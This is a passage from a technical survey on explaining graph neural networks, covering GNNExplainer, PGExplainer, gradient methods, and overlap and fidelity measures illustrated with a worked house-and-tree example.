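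All the models reached 100 percent accuracy, but the features' importance scores varied with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the node states and the random seed. Only the clustering coefficient had consistently low importance. The researchers had expected the number of neighbours to matter most, because the two types differ mainly in its distribution. In the GCN models it generally did not, and the neighbours' average and the core number often scored as high or higher. The researchers repeated the experiment with randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and a network of US airports. For each network they generated 300 graphs in three classes that preserved different amounts of the original structure. Accuracy was again 100 percent, and the importance scores again changed with the seed.

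The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than the instability is. In a Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three edges, nearly every node has a core number of exactly 3. In an Erdős–Rényi graph of the same density, about 6 percent of nodes have fewer than three neighbours and therefore a lower core number. A model could use core number to separate the two types of graph, and an explanation that gave core number a high score would then be faithful.

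Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge two possible causes of the instability. A new seed may produce a model that uses different features, or GNNExplainer may reach a different solution. Their comparison cannot separate the two because they retrained the models. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a comparison of explainers, GNNExplainer had stability scores of 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges in node classification, against 1.00 for the gradient methods, which have no random start. This suggests that retraining may account for much of the variation in the random-graph study, though the tasks differ. Running GNNExplainer several times on one fixed model would show how much its explanations of that model vary without retraining.

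### PGExplainer

PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, has nearly the same objective but does not optimise a new mask for every prediction. It trains one small neural network that computes an edge's score from the GNN's final states $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two nodes it joins:

$$m_{ij}=\mathrm{MLP}([z_i;z_j]).$$

During training, PGExplainer samples soft subgraphs according to these scores and compares the GNN's predictions on them with its original predictions. It trains on many graphs together, and can then score the edges of a new graph without further training. To explain the label of a single node, it also gives the edge-scoring network that node's state.

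PGExplainer's shared network removes the random start for each graph, but it must give the same score to edges whose ends have the same states. After one round of the simplified model in the running example, a node's state depends only on its number of neighbours. Four of the six house edges connect a node with two neighbours to a node with three. The two edges at the root of the tree and the edge between the house and leaf 13 do the same, so PGExplainer would have to give all seven edges the same score.

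### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient saliency asks how much the output $f$ would change if an input changed slightly. For edges and nodes the scores are

$$s_{ij}=\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega_{ij}}\right|_{\omega=1},\qquad s_v=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v}\right\rVert .$$

*Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) uses a variant that sets negative edge scores to zero, divides the rest by the largest score, and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges and the nodes they connect.

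For the edge counter, every undirected edge has a gradient of 2, because it carries one message in each direction. The node scores vary because a node's feature counts once for itself and once for each neighbour. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 in the house and nodes 7 to 12 in the tree score 4, the root scores 3, and most leaves score 2. Both maps are exact, but the edge map could be read as showing that the whole graph matters equally, while the node map ranks nine well-connected nodes highest.

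A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline $b$ to the real input $x$. Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard formula, which for feature $i$ is

$$IG_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+s(x-b)\bigr)\,ds.$$

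The scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, the difference between the model's output on the input and on the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it means that the scores depend on the choice of baseline. On one set of synthetic graphs with houses, Simpson and colleagues erased the features of the highest-scoring nodes. The model's confidence rose by 0.055 on average when the baseline was all zeros, and fell by 0.021 when it was random values from the features' normal range. Simpson and colleagues also object that a straight line from baseline to input ignores the structure of the graph. Their version follows shortest paths between nodes instead, but it does not satisfy ordinary completeness when there are several such paths.

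### Enough to keep the prediction, or sensitive to change

These methods give different results on a small example. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that either the triangle or the square of a house could be enough for a GNN to recognise it. Suppose a model's probability of "house" is $\min(1,\,t+q)$, where $t$ is the weight of the triangle's three edges and $q$ is the weight of the three lower sides of the square. Both weights are 1 in the real graph, so $t+q$ is twice what the model needs to reach a probability of 1. Occlusion, also in the table, applies to each part the removal test described earlier for blocks.

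| Method | Triangle | Lower sides | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | effect of a slight change |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | effect of removing this part alone |
| Integrated gradients, from weight 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | share of the rise from no house to a full house |
| GNNExplainer | near 1 or 0 | near 0 or 1 | membership of a small set that is enough |

If the size penalty is strong enough to offset the upward drift described earlier, GNNExplainer's optimiser brings $t+q$ to 1, since a smaller sum would hurt the prediction and a larger one would increase the size penalty. The entropy penalty favours giving one part full weight and the other none, and the random initialisation determines which part gets the weight.

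If the model's own partition has the house as its selected block, integrated gradients would highlight the whole block, GNNExplainer would highlight about half of it, and the gradient would be zero throughout. These results follow from what each method measures and would not mean that the block was wrong. A low GNNExplainer score for an edge shows that the model can make the same prediction without that edge, but the model may still use the edge when it is present.

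Methods also disagree on large trained models. In *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging*, Patel and Ganguly (2026) studied networks that identify which particle produced a jet, a spray of particles in a collider. Each node represents one splitting in the spray. For jets from the Higgs boson, they applied three explainers to the same network. GNNShap, which estimates an edge's average effect over many combinations of edges, concentrated its scores on the energetic splitting that reveals the boson. GNNExplainer and GradCAM, a gradient method, spread their scores over the whole range of splittings, with peaks less than a third as high. Patel and Ganguly consider both patterns physically meaningful and interpret the wider one as showing weak emissions that the network uses as context.

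### How GNNExplainer follows the gradients

Ying and colleagues argued that gradients suit graphs poorly, because an edge is either present or absent and a gradient can be large over only a tiny interval between the two. But GNNExplainer finds its own mask by gradient descent, and He and colleagues show that the size of the gradient doesn't affect an edge's best weight if raising the weight from 0 to 1 always moves the score for the predicted label in the same direction. The best weight is 1 if the score always increases and 0 if it always decreases. For a GNN with one linear layer, GNNExplainer's objective amounts to keeping the edges with positive gradients.

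They tested this on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which ten were red, ten were blue and the rest grey. A one-layer GNN learned to tell whether a node had more red or blue neighbours. GNNExplainer's masks were almost identical to a map that marks the edges with clearly positive gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the two maps are proportional). For a four-layer GNN that predicted the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity was 0.85.

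In the red and blue graphs, GNNExplainer also misses evidence against a label. For a node labelled "red", an edge to a blue neighbour counts against the label and an edge to a grey one is irrelevant, but GNNExplainer gives both a score near zero. The researchers recovered the opposing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with "blue" as the target. When they subtracted the second map from the first, the result had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients.

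The condition that a gradient keeps its sign often fails in graph classification. He and colleagues lowered each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. Few gradients changed sign in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. Their result is therefore a guide to GNNExplainer's behaviour in the running example, but not a guarantee. Where the condition holds, GNNExplainer and positive gradients agree largely by construction, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation.

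### From edge scores to node scores

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer usually score edges, as GSAT does, so comparing their output with a partition of the nodes requires a rule for converting edge scores to nodes. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) takes the nodes at the ends of the selected edges. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) gives an edge's score to the node that sends the message. *Illuminati* (2023), an explainer for cybersecurity, takes the geometric mean of the scores of a node's outgoing edges, treats incoming messages separately, and then combines the two results.

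Suppose an explainer gives 0.9 to the triangle's three edges, 0.8 to the edge between node 4 and leaf 13, and 0.1 to the other 17 edges. Each edge has the same score in both directions. The table shows which nodes score above 0.5 under each of three rules.

| Node score | Node 1 | Nodes 2 and 3 | Node 4 | Leaf 13 | Nodes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest edge score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 13 |
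| Average | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 1 |

The same edge map thus gives five, three or one selected nodes depending on the rule, and its overlap with the house changes even though the model and the explainer stay the same. An average lowers the scores of nodes with many edges, and a geometric mean lowers them further, because a single low edge score reduces the whole product. Keeping the five highest-scoring nodes instead of using a threshold would give nodes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 13 under all three rules.

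*Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* avoids the conversion for GNNExplainer by learning one mask value per node. But masking a node's features leaves its edges in place, so the mask value measures something slightly different from the importance of the node's connections.

### Explaining the whole model or only its classifier

In a self-explainable GNN, $f(G)=g(e(G))$, the extractor $e$ selects part of the graph and the classifier $g$ makes a prediction from it. One can run a post-hoc explainer on $g$ alone, masking edges of the part already selected, or on the whole model $f$, masking edges of the original graph. In the second case, the extractor runs again on the masked graph and may select a different part.

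In the earlier example, the model detects the tree, which accompanies most houses in its training data, and passes the house to the classifier as a signal. The classifier receives only the house's five nodes and six edges, so an explainer for the classifier can highlight nothing else. If it has to choose five nodes, it will match the selected block perfectly, but that match doesn't show how the extractor chose the block. Removing the tree from the input to the whole model may stop the extractor from selecting the house, which would reveal the tree's importance.

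In practice, a mask on the whole model affects both parts. Debian's copy of PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py* applies an edge mask to every message-passing layer the user has not excluded. This can change the extractor's scores, because the extractor computes them from node states and masking edges changes the messages that produce those states. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when self-explainable GNNs were given their own weighted explanations as input, some edge scores changed, mostly those of edges outside the known motif. A whole-model explainer therefore measures the effect of the edges combined with the change in the extractor's scores on an unfamiliar graph.

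Gradient-based explainers can also miss the extractor's role. If the extractor makes a hard yes-or-no selection, a slight change in the input usually doesn't change the selection, and the gradient through that step is zero. In the example, the tree edges would then have zero gradients even when the gradients are computed through the whole model, although removing the tree could reverse the prediction. GNNExplainer has the same problem because it uses gradients to adjust its mask. Removing parts of the input outright, as occlusion does, can reveal this dependence if the removed part is large enough to change the extractor's selection.

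## Measuring overlap between a partition and a saliency map

Once a threshold or a top-$k$ rule has turned a saliency map into a set of nodes, one can compare that set with the model's selected block. The usual measure is the Jaccard score, the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

The score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no node in common. In the running example, the selected block is the house (nodes 1 to 5), and the explainer's top five are nodes 1, 2, 3, 9 and 13. The two sets contain seven distinct nodes and share three of them, so $J=3/7\approx0.43$.

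### Similar scores, different overlaps

Suppose another model forms coarser groups. Its selected block has twelve nodes: the house and the half of the tree attached to it (nodes 7, 9, 10 and 13 to 16). The explainer picks the same five nodes as before, all of which are in the block, so $J=5/12=0.42$.

The two Jaccard scores are almost equal, although two of the explainer's five nodes are outside the house and none are outside the larger block. The score for the larger block is low only because the sets differ in size. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so the highest possible score is the smaller size divided by the larger. For sets of five and twelve nodes, that maximum is 5/12, which is the score the explainer got.

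Containment scores distinguish the two situations. They divide the number of shared nodes by the size of one set only.

| | House (5 nodes) | House and half the tree (12 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard score | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Highest possible Jaccard score | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Share of the explainer's nodes that are in the block | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Share of the block that the explainer found | 0.60 | 0.42 |
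| Dice score | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Both containment scores are needed, since a block of all twenty nodes would contain any explainer's top five.

The Dice score in the last row is the harmonic mean of the two containment scores. If one set is the known right answer, they are precision and recall, and the Dice score is the F1 score. It follows directly from the Jaccard score:

$$D=\frac{2|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}=\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

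Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) report both Jaccard and Dice scores for *BetaExplainer*, a probabilistic explainer for GNNs. For a single pair of sets, either score determines the other, but their averages over several graphs can rank methods differently. If one method has Jaccard scores of 0.5 and 0.5 on two graphs and another has 1 and 0.1, the second has the higher average Jaccard score (0.55 against 0.50) but the lower average Dice score (0.59 against 0.67).

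An unstable explainer also lowers the highest Jaccard score a block can average across runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP, a popular explainer that estimates each feature's average effect over combinations of the others. For one loan applicant, with the credit model unchanged, two runs had no top-three features in common. Because $1-J$ obeys the triangle inequality, any block's average Jaccard score with two such non-overlapping sets is at most 0.5.

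### Chance overlap

Random explanations can also overlap with the correct explanation. On all but one dataset in *GInX-Eval* (2023), a test of GNN explanations, removing random edges harmed the model about as much as removing the known motif, partly because some of the random edges belonged to the motif.

For nodes, the calculation is short. Let the block have $a$ of the graph's $n$ nodes, and draw $b$ nodes at random. Each drawn node has probability $a/n$ of being in the block, so the expected number of shared nodes is $ab/n$. That is 1.25 for the house and 3 for the twelve-node block. The number of shared nodes, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

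$$P(X=x)=\binom{a}{x}\binom{n-a}{b-x}\Big/\binom{n}{b}.$$

There are 15,504 ways to choose five nodes out of twenty. Of these, 1,050 share exactly three nodes with the house, 75 share four and one shares all five. The probability of at least three shared nodes is therefore 1,126/15,504, or about 0.07. The larger block contains all five nodes in 792 of the choices, which gives a probability of about 0.05. Its overlap is therefore slightly less likely to occur by chance, even though its Jaccard score is slightly lower.

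Averaging the Jaccard score over the same distribution gives a chance level of 0.15 for the house and 0.22 for the larger block. *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) uses this kind of expected value as a baseline for judging whether an algorithm picks stable subsets. One can also build the baseline into the score, by subtracting it from both the observed score and the highest possible score and dividing the first difference by the second. The result is 0.32 for the house and 1 for the larger block. When both sets have $k$ elements out of $d$ and share $r$, the consistency index, which *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) reports beside the Jaccard score, makes a similar correction to the intersection:

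$$I_C=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

For the house it is $(60-25)/75=0.47$.

A probability of 0.07 on one graph is weak evidence, but a test set usually has many graphs. Across 100 such graphs, the average Jaccard score for random sets would nearly always be between 0.13 and 0.18, so an average of 0.43 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The chance level also falls as graphs grow. If the running example had 100 nodes instead of 20, two random five-node sets would share at least three nodes with probability 0.0006. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) shows this effect for sets of ten attention heads in language models, using the same hypergeometric test.

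Here $n$ should count only the nodes that could have been chosen. Suppose a GNN with three rounds of message passing classifies the roof node of the house. Only six nodes are within three steps of the roof: the five in the house and leaf 13. Any two sets of five drawn from those six share at least four nodes, so the Jaccard score is at least 0.67. Calculating chance overlap from all twenty nodes would make even that minimum score look like strong agreement.

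### Random connected subgraphs

Drawing nodes independently also makes the baseline too easy to beat. The nodes of a motif are next to each other, and so are many of an explainer's top nodes, because neighbours exchange messages and an edge score counts for both of its ends. An explainer that highlighted an arbitrary neighbourhood would rarely overlap the house, but when it did, the overlap would often include several nodes.

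A stricter baseline samples only connected subgraphs. The 20-node graph has 54 connected sets of five nodes, and nine of them share at least three nodes with the house. The probability of that much overlap rises from 0.07 to 0.17. However, the average Jaccard score falls from 0.15 to 0.12 because 38 of the 54 sets are entirely in the tree.

The explainer's own set has two disconnected parts, the triangle and the pair of nodes 9 and 13. The closest comparison is with the 362 sets that also consist of a connected group of three nodes and a separate connected pair. Of these, 95 (26 percent) share at least three nodes with the house. So an overlap that looked fairly unusual among scattered nodes is quite ordinary among sets of the same shape. If the overlap were consistently this large over many graphs, though, it would be easy to rule out even this baseline as the explanation.

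### Choosing the block that matches best

The comparisons so far assume that the block was selected in advance. DiffPool and similar models produce clusters but don't identify which one mattered, so an analyst may be tempted to compare the saliency map with every cluster and report the best match.

Suppose a model divides the twenty nodes into four blocks of five. At least one block must then contain two or more of the explainer's top five nodes, so the best-matching block has a Jaccard score of at least $2/8=0.25$, whatever the explainer's scores are. If the top five nodes are random, the expected best score is 0.31, twice the expected score for a block chosen in advance. The probability that some block contains at least three of them is 0.29, compared with 0.07 for a block chosen in advance.

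One remedy is to choose the block before looking at the saliency map, either by using the model's own weights or by removing each block in turn. The other is to find the best match for each random set too, so that they have the same advantage. A score of 0.43 would then be compared with the random sets' 0.31.

Picking the best of several results inflates scores in the same way. Sloneker and colleagues, for example, evaluated explainers on their simulated graphs by the best-performing subgraph, following the convention of the simulator they used. Such scores measure what an explainer can achieve in a favourable case and will usually be higher than its average.

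### Where to cut the saliency map

The result also depends on how many nodes count as highlighted. Suppose the explainer's scores in the running example are 0.95 for node 2, 0.90 for node 3, 0.85 for node 1, 0.80 for node 13, 0.75 for node 9, 0.70 for node 4 and 0.65 for node 5. The other thirteen nodes have distinct scores between 0 and 0.1. The table compares the top $k$ nodes with the house.

| $k$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
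|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Highest possible score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Of these values, only $k = 5$ gives a score below the ceiling. It is also the most demanding, because it is the only one at which the score could have been 1. Someone who tried all six and reported the best score would report 0.71.

*B-cos GNNs* sets $k$ to the size of the known motif, which removes the size ceiling. But that size is unknown outside synthetic data, and using it reveals part of the answer, as with GNNExplainer. Himmelhuber and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a good threshold on a test set and checking that the reduced subgraph still leads to the same prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (2021) reports GNNExplainer's results for one to five edges as well as for the motif size.

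When a saliency map is compared with the model's own partition, $k$ can be the size of the selected block. This needs no ground truth, but the model's partition then fixes the size of the explanation, so the comparison tests only which nodes the explainer selects.

Fixed rules can also keep too many nodes. A widely used benchmark, described at the end of this section, keeps the top 25 percent. Here that is five of the twenty nodes, which matches the size of the house. If the same house were attached to a tree of 31 nodes, the rule would keep nine nodes, and even a perfect map would score only 5/9, or 0.56.

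Simpson and colleagues found no threshold specified in the literature. They rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 and kept those above 0.8. In the running example, this keeps nodes 1, 2, 3 and 13 and gives a Jaccard score of 0.50. If node 2 had a score of 2 instead of 0.95, it alone would pass the threshold, and the Jaccard score would drop to 0.20 even though the ranking of the nodes would be unchanged.

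Cutting two saliency maps at the same $k$ has a different effect, because both sets grow with $k$ until they contain everything. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found that agreement between explainers of a text classifier generally rose as $k$ approached the length of the sentence. The minimum overlap can be high when the input is small. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared explainers' top five features on a dataset of criminal defendants with only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, so their Jaccard score is at least 3/7, or 0.43, the same as in the running example.

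Kamp and colleagues propose letting the scores determine $k$ by keeping each word that scores higher than the words on either side of it and higher than the sentence's average. For the two explainers whose figures they give, the method kept between four and eight words on average from sentences averaging 21 words, while people had highlighted about four. The method doesn't transfer well to graphs, because a motif is a group of neighbours and the method keeps only the highest-scoring of them. If we compare each node in the running example with its neighbours in the graph, the method keeps only nodes 2 and 13, and the Jaccard score is 1/6.

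Measuring overlap at several values of $k$ avoids relying on a single cutoff. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which compares explanations of equally accurate models, reports overlap at the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 percent. For a partition, the overlap at each $k$ should be shown with its ceiling and chance level, since both change with $k$.

### Measures that use the order of the scores

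AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen node in the block has a higher score than a randomly chosen node outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The house and the tree form $5\times15=75$ pairs of nodes. The explainer's scores put four pairs in the wrong order, because nodes 4 and 5 score below nodes 9 and 13. The AUROC is therefore $71/75=0.95$, which makes the overlap look much better than a Jaccard score of 0.43 does.

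AUROC can differ between saliency maps even when the Jaccard score is the same. If nodes 4 and 5 had the two lowest scores in the graph instead of narrowly missing the top five, the Jaccard score would still be 0.43, but the AUROC would be 0.60. But irrelevant nodes with low scores can inflate AUROC. Adding 80 of them to the original example would raise it to 0.99, though the explainer's top five would be as wrong as before. *B-cos GNNs* uses the Jaccard score as its main measure because AUROC can be high when the top nodes aren't the motif. The choice affected its results. On one dataset, GNNExplainer had a slightly higher Jaccard score than integrated gradients but a lower AUROC.

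Rank correlation compares the order of two lists, but a selected block has no order, since each node is either in or out. If no two nodes in the map are tied, Spearman's rank correlation between the map and the block is a rescaled AUROC that can't reach 1. For a block of five nodes out of twenty, a map that ranks all five above the rest has a correlation of 0.75, and the explainer in the example has 0.67.

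Rank correlation is more useful when the model itself scores each node. Suppose the model's five largest contributions belong to nodes 3, 2, 1, 4 and 5, in that order, and all are positive except node 2's. The explainer's top five are nodes 2, 3, 1, 13 and 9, all positive. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists about what they would call disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. The last two measures apply to a set of items the user chooses, here nodes 1, 2 and 3.

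| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain | 3/5 |
| Rank agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain at the same rank | 1/5 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top $k$ that both lists contain with the same rank and sign | 1/5 |
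| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over the chosen items | 0.50 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of chosen items that both lists put in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues used six measures to show that post-hoc explainers often disagree. Each measure defines disagreement differently, so their scores aren't interchangeable. Only feature agreement works for a plain block. If $k$ is the size of the block, feature agreement equals the Dice score, so it contains the same information as the Jaccard score.

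Rank measures can also give weight to differences that don't matter. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, construct two saliency maps for a positive seven-word film review. Both give the word "great" nearly all the importance, at 1.00 and 0.80. The maps rank the other six words in opposite orders, but all of those words score between 0.01 and 0.06. Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43, which suggests strong disagreement, while Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore prefer Pearson's. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, give an example in which the rank correlation is higher. Two maps have a Spearman correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of −0.83, because the Spearman calculation ranks scores by size and ignores their signs. They use both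 correlations.

Hwang and colleagues use rank-biased overlap, which averages the overlap between two rankings' top one, top two, top three items and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists. Changes among the unimportant items therefore have little effect on the score.

### Comparing whole partitions

All these measures deal with one selected block. The Rand index compares complete partitions. It is the share of node pairs on which two partitions agree, either because both put the two nodes together or because both separate them. Separating the top $k$ nodes from the rest turns a saliency map into a partition with two blocks.

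In the running example, the partition into house and tree agrees with the partition into top five and rest on 126 of the 190 pairs, a Rand index of 0.66. This sounds better than it is. *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) gives an example in which two random partitions have a Rand index of 0.677. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the value expected by chance:

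$$\text{ARI}=\frac{R-E[R]}{1-E[R]}.$$

The expected value $E[R]$ is the average of $R$ over random shuffles of the nodes that keep block sizes fixed, as *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) explains. The adjusted index is 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones. For the two random partitions it is −0.014.

The adjusted Rand index is 0.30 for the house. It is 0.04 for the model with the twelve-node block, treating the remaining eight nodes as the other block, even though the twelve-node block contains all of the explainer's top nodes. The score is low because the model groups the block's other seven nodes with the top five, while the explainer's partition groups them with the rest. The Jaccard score is about the same for the two overlaps, containment of the explainer's nodes is higher for the larger block, and the adjusted Rand index is higher for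 the house.

The adjusted Rand index also ignores which block the model selected. Suppose the model separates the house from the fifteen-node tree and selects the house, but an explainer gives its fifteen highest scores to the tree. Separating the top fifteen nodes from the rest reproduces the model's partition, so the adjusted Rand index is 1. The Jaccard score is 0 because the selected block and the top nodes don't overlap. The adjusted Rand index can show whether the explainer and the model divide the graph in the same place, but it can't replace a comparison of the selected block with the top nodes.

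### Overlap with the motif and overlap between explanations

Many papers that report a Jaccard score for GNN explanations compare the explanation with a ground-truth motif instead of another explanation. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, made this the accuracy measure of GraphXAI, a software library for testing explainers, and it is their rule that keeps the top 25 percent of nodes, edges or features. Written with true positives, false positives and false negatives, the score is

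$$J=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}.$$

Some graphs have several correct answers, such as a molecule with two chemical groups, either of which is enough to make it mutagenic. GraphXAI compares the explanation with each valid answer and keeps the highest score. This is reasonable, since an explainer shouldn't be penalized for finding one sufficient group instead of the other, but it raises the chance level, just as choosing the best block does. In a 20-node graph, the probability that five random nodes share at least three with a five-node motif is 0.07 if there is one motif and 0.15 if there are two separate ones. Agarwal and colleagues include random explanations as a reference, which reveals this effect if the random explanations are also compared with every valid answer and given their highest score.

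A score against the motif measures plausibility, but Agarwal and colleagues caution that it isn't a valid test of the explainer if the model uses a different pattern. A Jaccard score between the model's selected block and the explainer's top nodes doesn't involve the motif, and neither score can replace the other.

The triangle inequality gives the exact relation between them. If $S$ is the selected block, $T$ the explainer's top nodes and $M$ the motif, then

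$$J(S,T)\ \ge\ J(S,M)+J(T,M)-1.$$

If both explanations score 0.9 against the motif, they must score at least 0.8 against each other. If both score 0.5, the formula doesn't guarantee any overlap between them. One explanation could consist of the roof and shoulders of the house, and the other of its two bottom corners. They would score 0.6 and 0.4 against the house but share no nodes.

Two explanations can also agree completely and both miss the motif. If a model relies on the tree, the selected block and the explainer's top nodes may both be the tree. Their Jaccard score is then 1, and each scores 0 against the house motif, although both describe the model correctly.

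## What faithfulness means and how it is tested

Testing faithfulness requires running the model again, unlike computing an overlap score, because inspecting a trained network doesn't reveal which nodes it used. Researchers change part of the input and observe the prediction. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when everything outside the explanation is changed, and necessary if the prediction changes when the explanation is altered or removed.

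### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a model gives graph $G$ the label $\hat y$ with probability $f_{\hat y}(G)$, and $R$ is the part of $G$ that the explanation selects. The most common scores measure how much of that probability a deletion costs:

$$\mathrm{Fid}^-=f_{\hat y}(G)-f_{\hat y}(R),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^+=f_{\hat y}(G)-f_{\hat y}(G\setminus R).$$

Fid− is the loss when the model receives only the explanation, so a low score indicates that the explanation is sufficient. Fid+ is the loss when the model receives everything except the explanation, so a high score indicates that the explanation is necessary.

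The model discussed earlier recognises a house from either its triangle or the three lower sides of its square. The table compares it with a stricter model that needs both. The deletions remove edges but not nodes.

| Model needs | Explanation | Probability with only the explanation | Fid− | Probability without it | Fid+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either part | triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| either part | whole house | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
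| both parts | triangle | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both parts | whole house | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The triangle is sufficient but unnecessary for the first model, and necessary but insufficient for the stricter one. If the explanation is a block of nodes, the result also depends on which edges are removed with them. Deleting nodes 1, 2 and 3 removes the triangle and two of the lower sides. Neither part is then intact, so the first model's Fid+ for the triangle rises from 0 to 1.

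Large explanations do well on both tests. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, points out that the full input is also a faithful explanation, so a score means little without the explanation's size. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) leaves size out of its metrics because rewarding small explanations can favour those that omit critical features.

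Papers use the names of these tests inconsistently. Azzolin and colleagues class Fid+ as a test of necessity, as above, but Proszewska and Siddharth write that fidelity+ is "also called sufficiency", and use "necessity" to mean that an explanation should contain only the most critical features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that researchers who work on text call the Fid+ subtraction "comprehensiveness" and the Fid− subtraction "sufficiency", so a low sufficiency score means a sufficient explanation. A reader has to check the formula to see what it deletes and whether a high or low score is good.

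Explanations from well-known methods often fail the sufficiency test. Himmelhuber and colleagues fed reduced explanations back to a GNN trained on the original house dataset. The predicted label changed for 19 percent of GNNExplainer's explanations and 18 percent of PGExplainer's. For roof nodes, GNNExplainer's six-edge explanations changed the label 66 percent of the time. CF-GNNExplainer did worse, at 39 percent overall, but it is designed to find the smallest deletion that changes the label, so it targets necessity rather than sufficiency.

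### Graphs the model has never seen

Deleting nodes produces graphs unlike those in the training data. If the prediction then changes, the deleted nodes may have mattered, or the change may be due only to the unfamiliar input.

The edge counter from the first section shows how much this can distort a test. It adds up the node states after one round and outputs "house" if the total exceeds 61. A second version could average the states instead and output "house" if the average exceeds 3.05. Since 61 divided by 20 is 3.05, the two versions agree on every 20-node graph, so no accuracy test on such graphs could distinguish them.

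| Input | Total | Answer | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole graph | 62 | house | 3.10 | house |
| nodes 1 to 5 only | 17 | ring | 3.40 | house |
| nodes 6 to 20 only | 43 | ring | 2.87 | ring |

With the house as the explanation, the first version fails the sufficiency test and the second passes. They differ only in how they handle five-node graphs, which neither was trained on. Proszewska and Siddharth reviewed earlier papers and counted 16 that tested sufficiency, 14 of which did not account for unfamiliar inputs.

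Randomising is an alternative to deletion. *Zorro* (2021), a post-hoc explainer, includes a score called RDT-Fidelity, which *BAGEL* also uses. It keeps the features in the explanation, repeatedly replaces all the others with random values, and averages the results. The graph keeps its nodes and edges, so it looks less strange than it would after deletion. But every node in the running example has the feature 1, so if the replacement values come from the data, they change nothing and any explanation would pass.

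Some tests instead replace everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. This can expose reliance on the outside part that deletion misses. The classifier described earlier looks only at the base. Deleting the tree leaves its answer unchanged, so the house looks sufficient, but swapping in the ladder changes the answer. Where parts do not combine so freely, as in molecules, a swap can itself create an implausible graph.

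### Robust fidelity

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, deletes less. Instead of removing everything outside the explanation, it removes edges there at random and averages the loss over many samples:

$$\mathrm{RFid}^-=\mathbb{E}_{G'}\bigl[f_{\hat y}(G)-f_{\hat y}(G')\bigr].$$

Here $G'$ is the graph after the random removals. The counterpart RFid+ removes random edges from the explanation itself.

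In the running example, if each of the 15 edges outside the house is removed with probability 0.1, at least one is missing in 79 percent of samples, and both versions of the edge counter then output "ring". They correctly get the same score because the sampled graphs still have 20 nodes.

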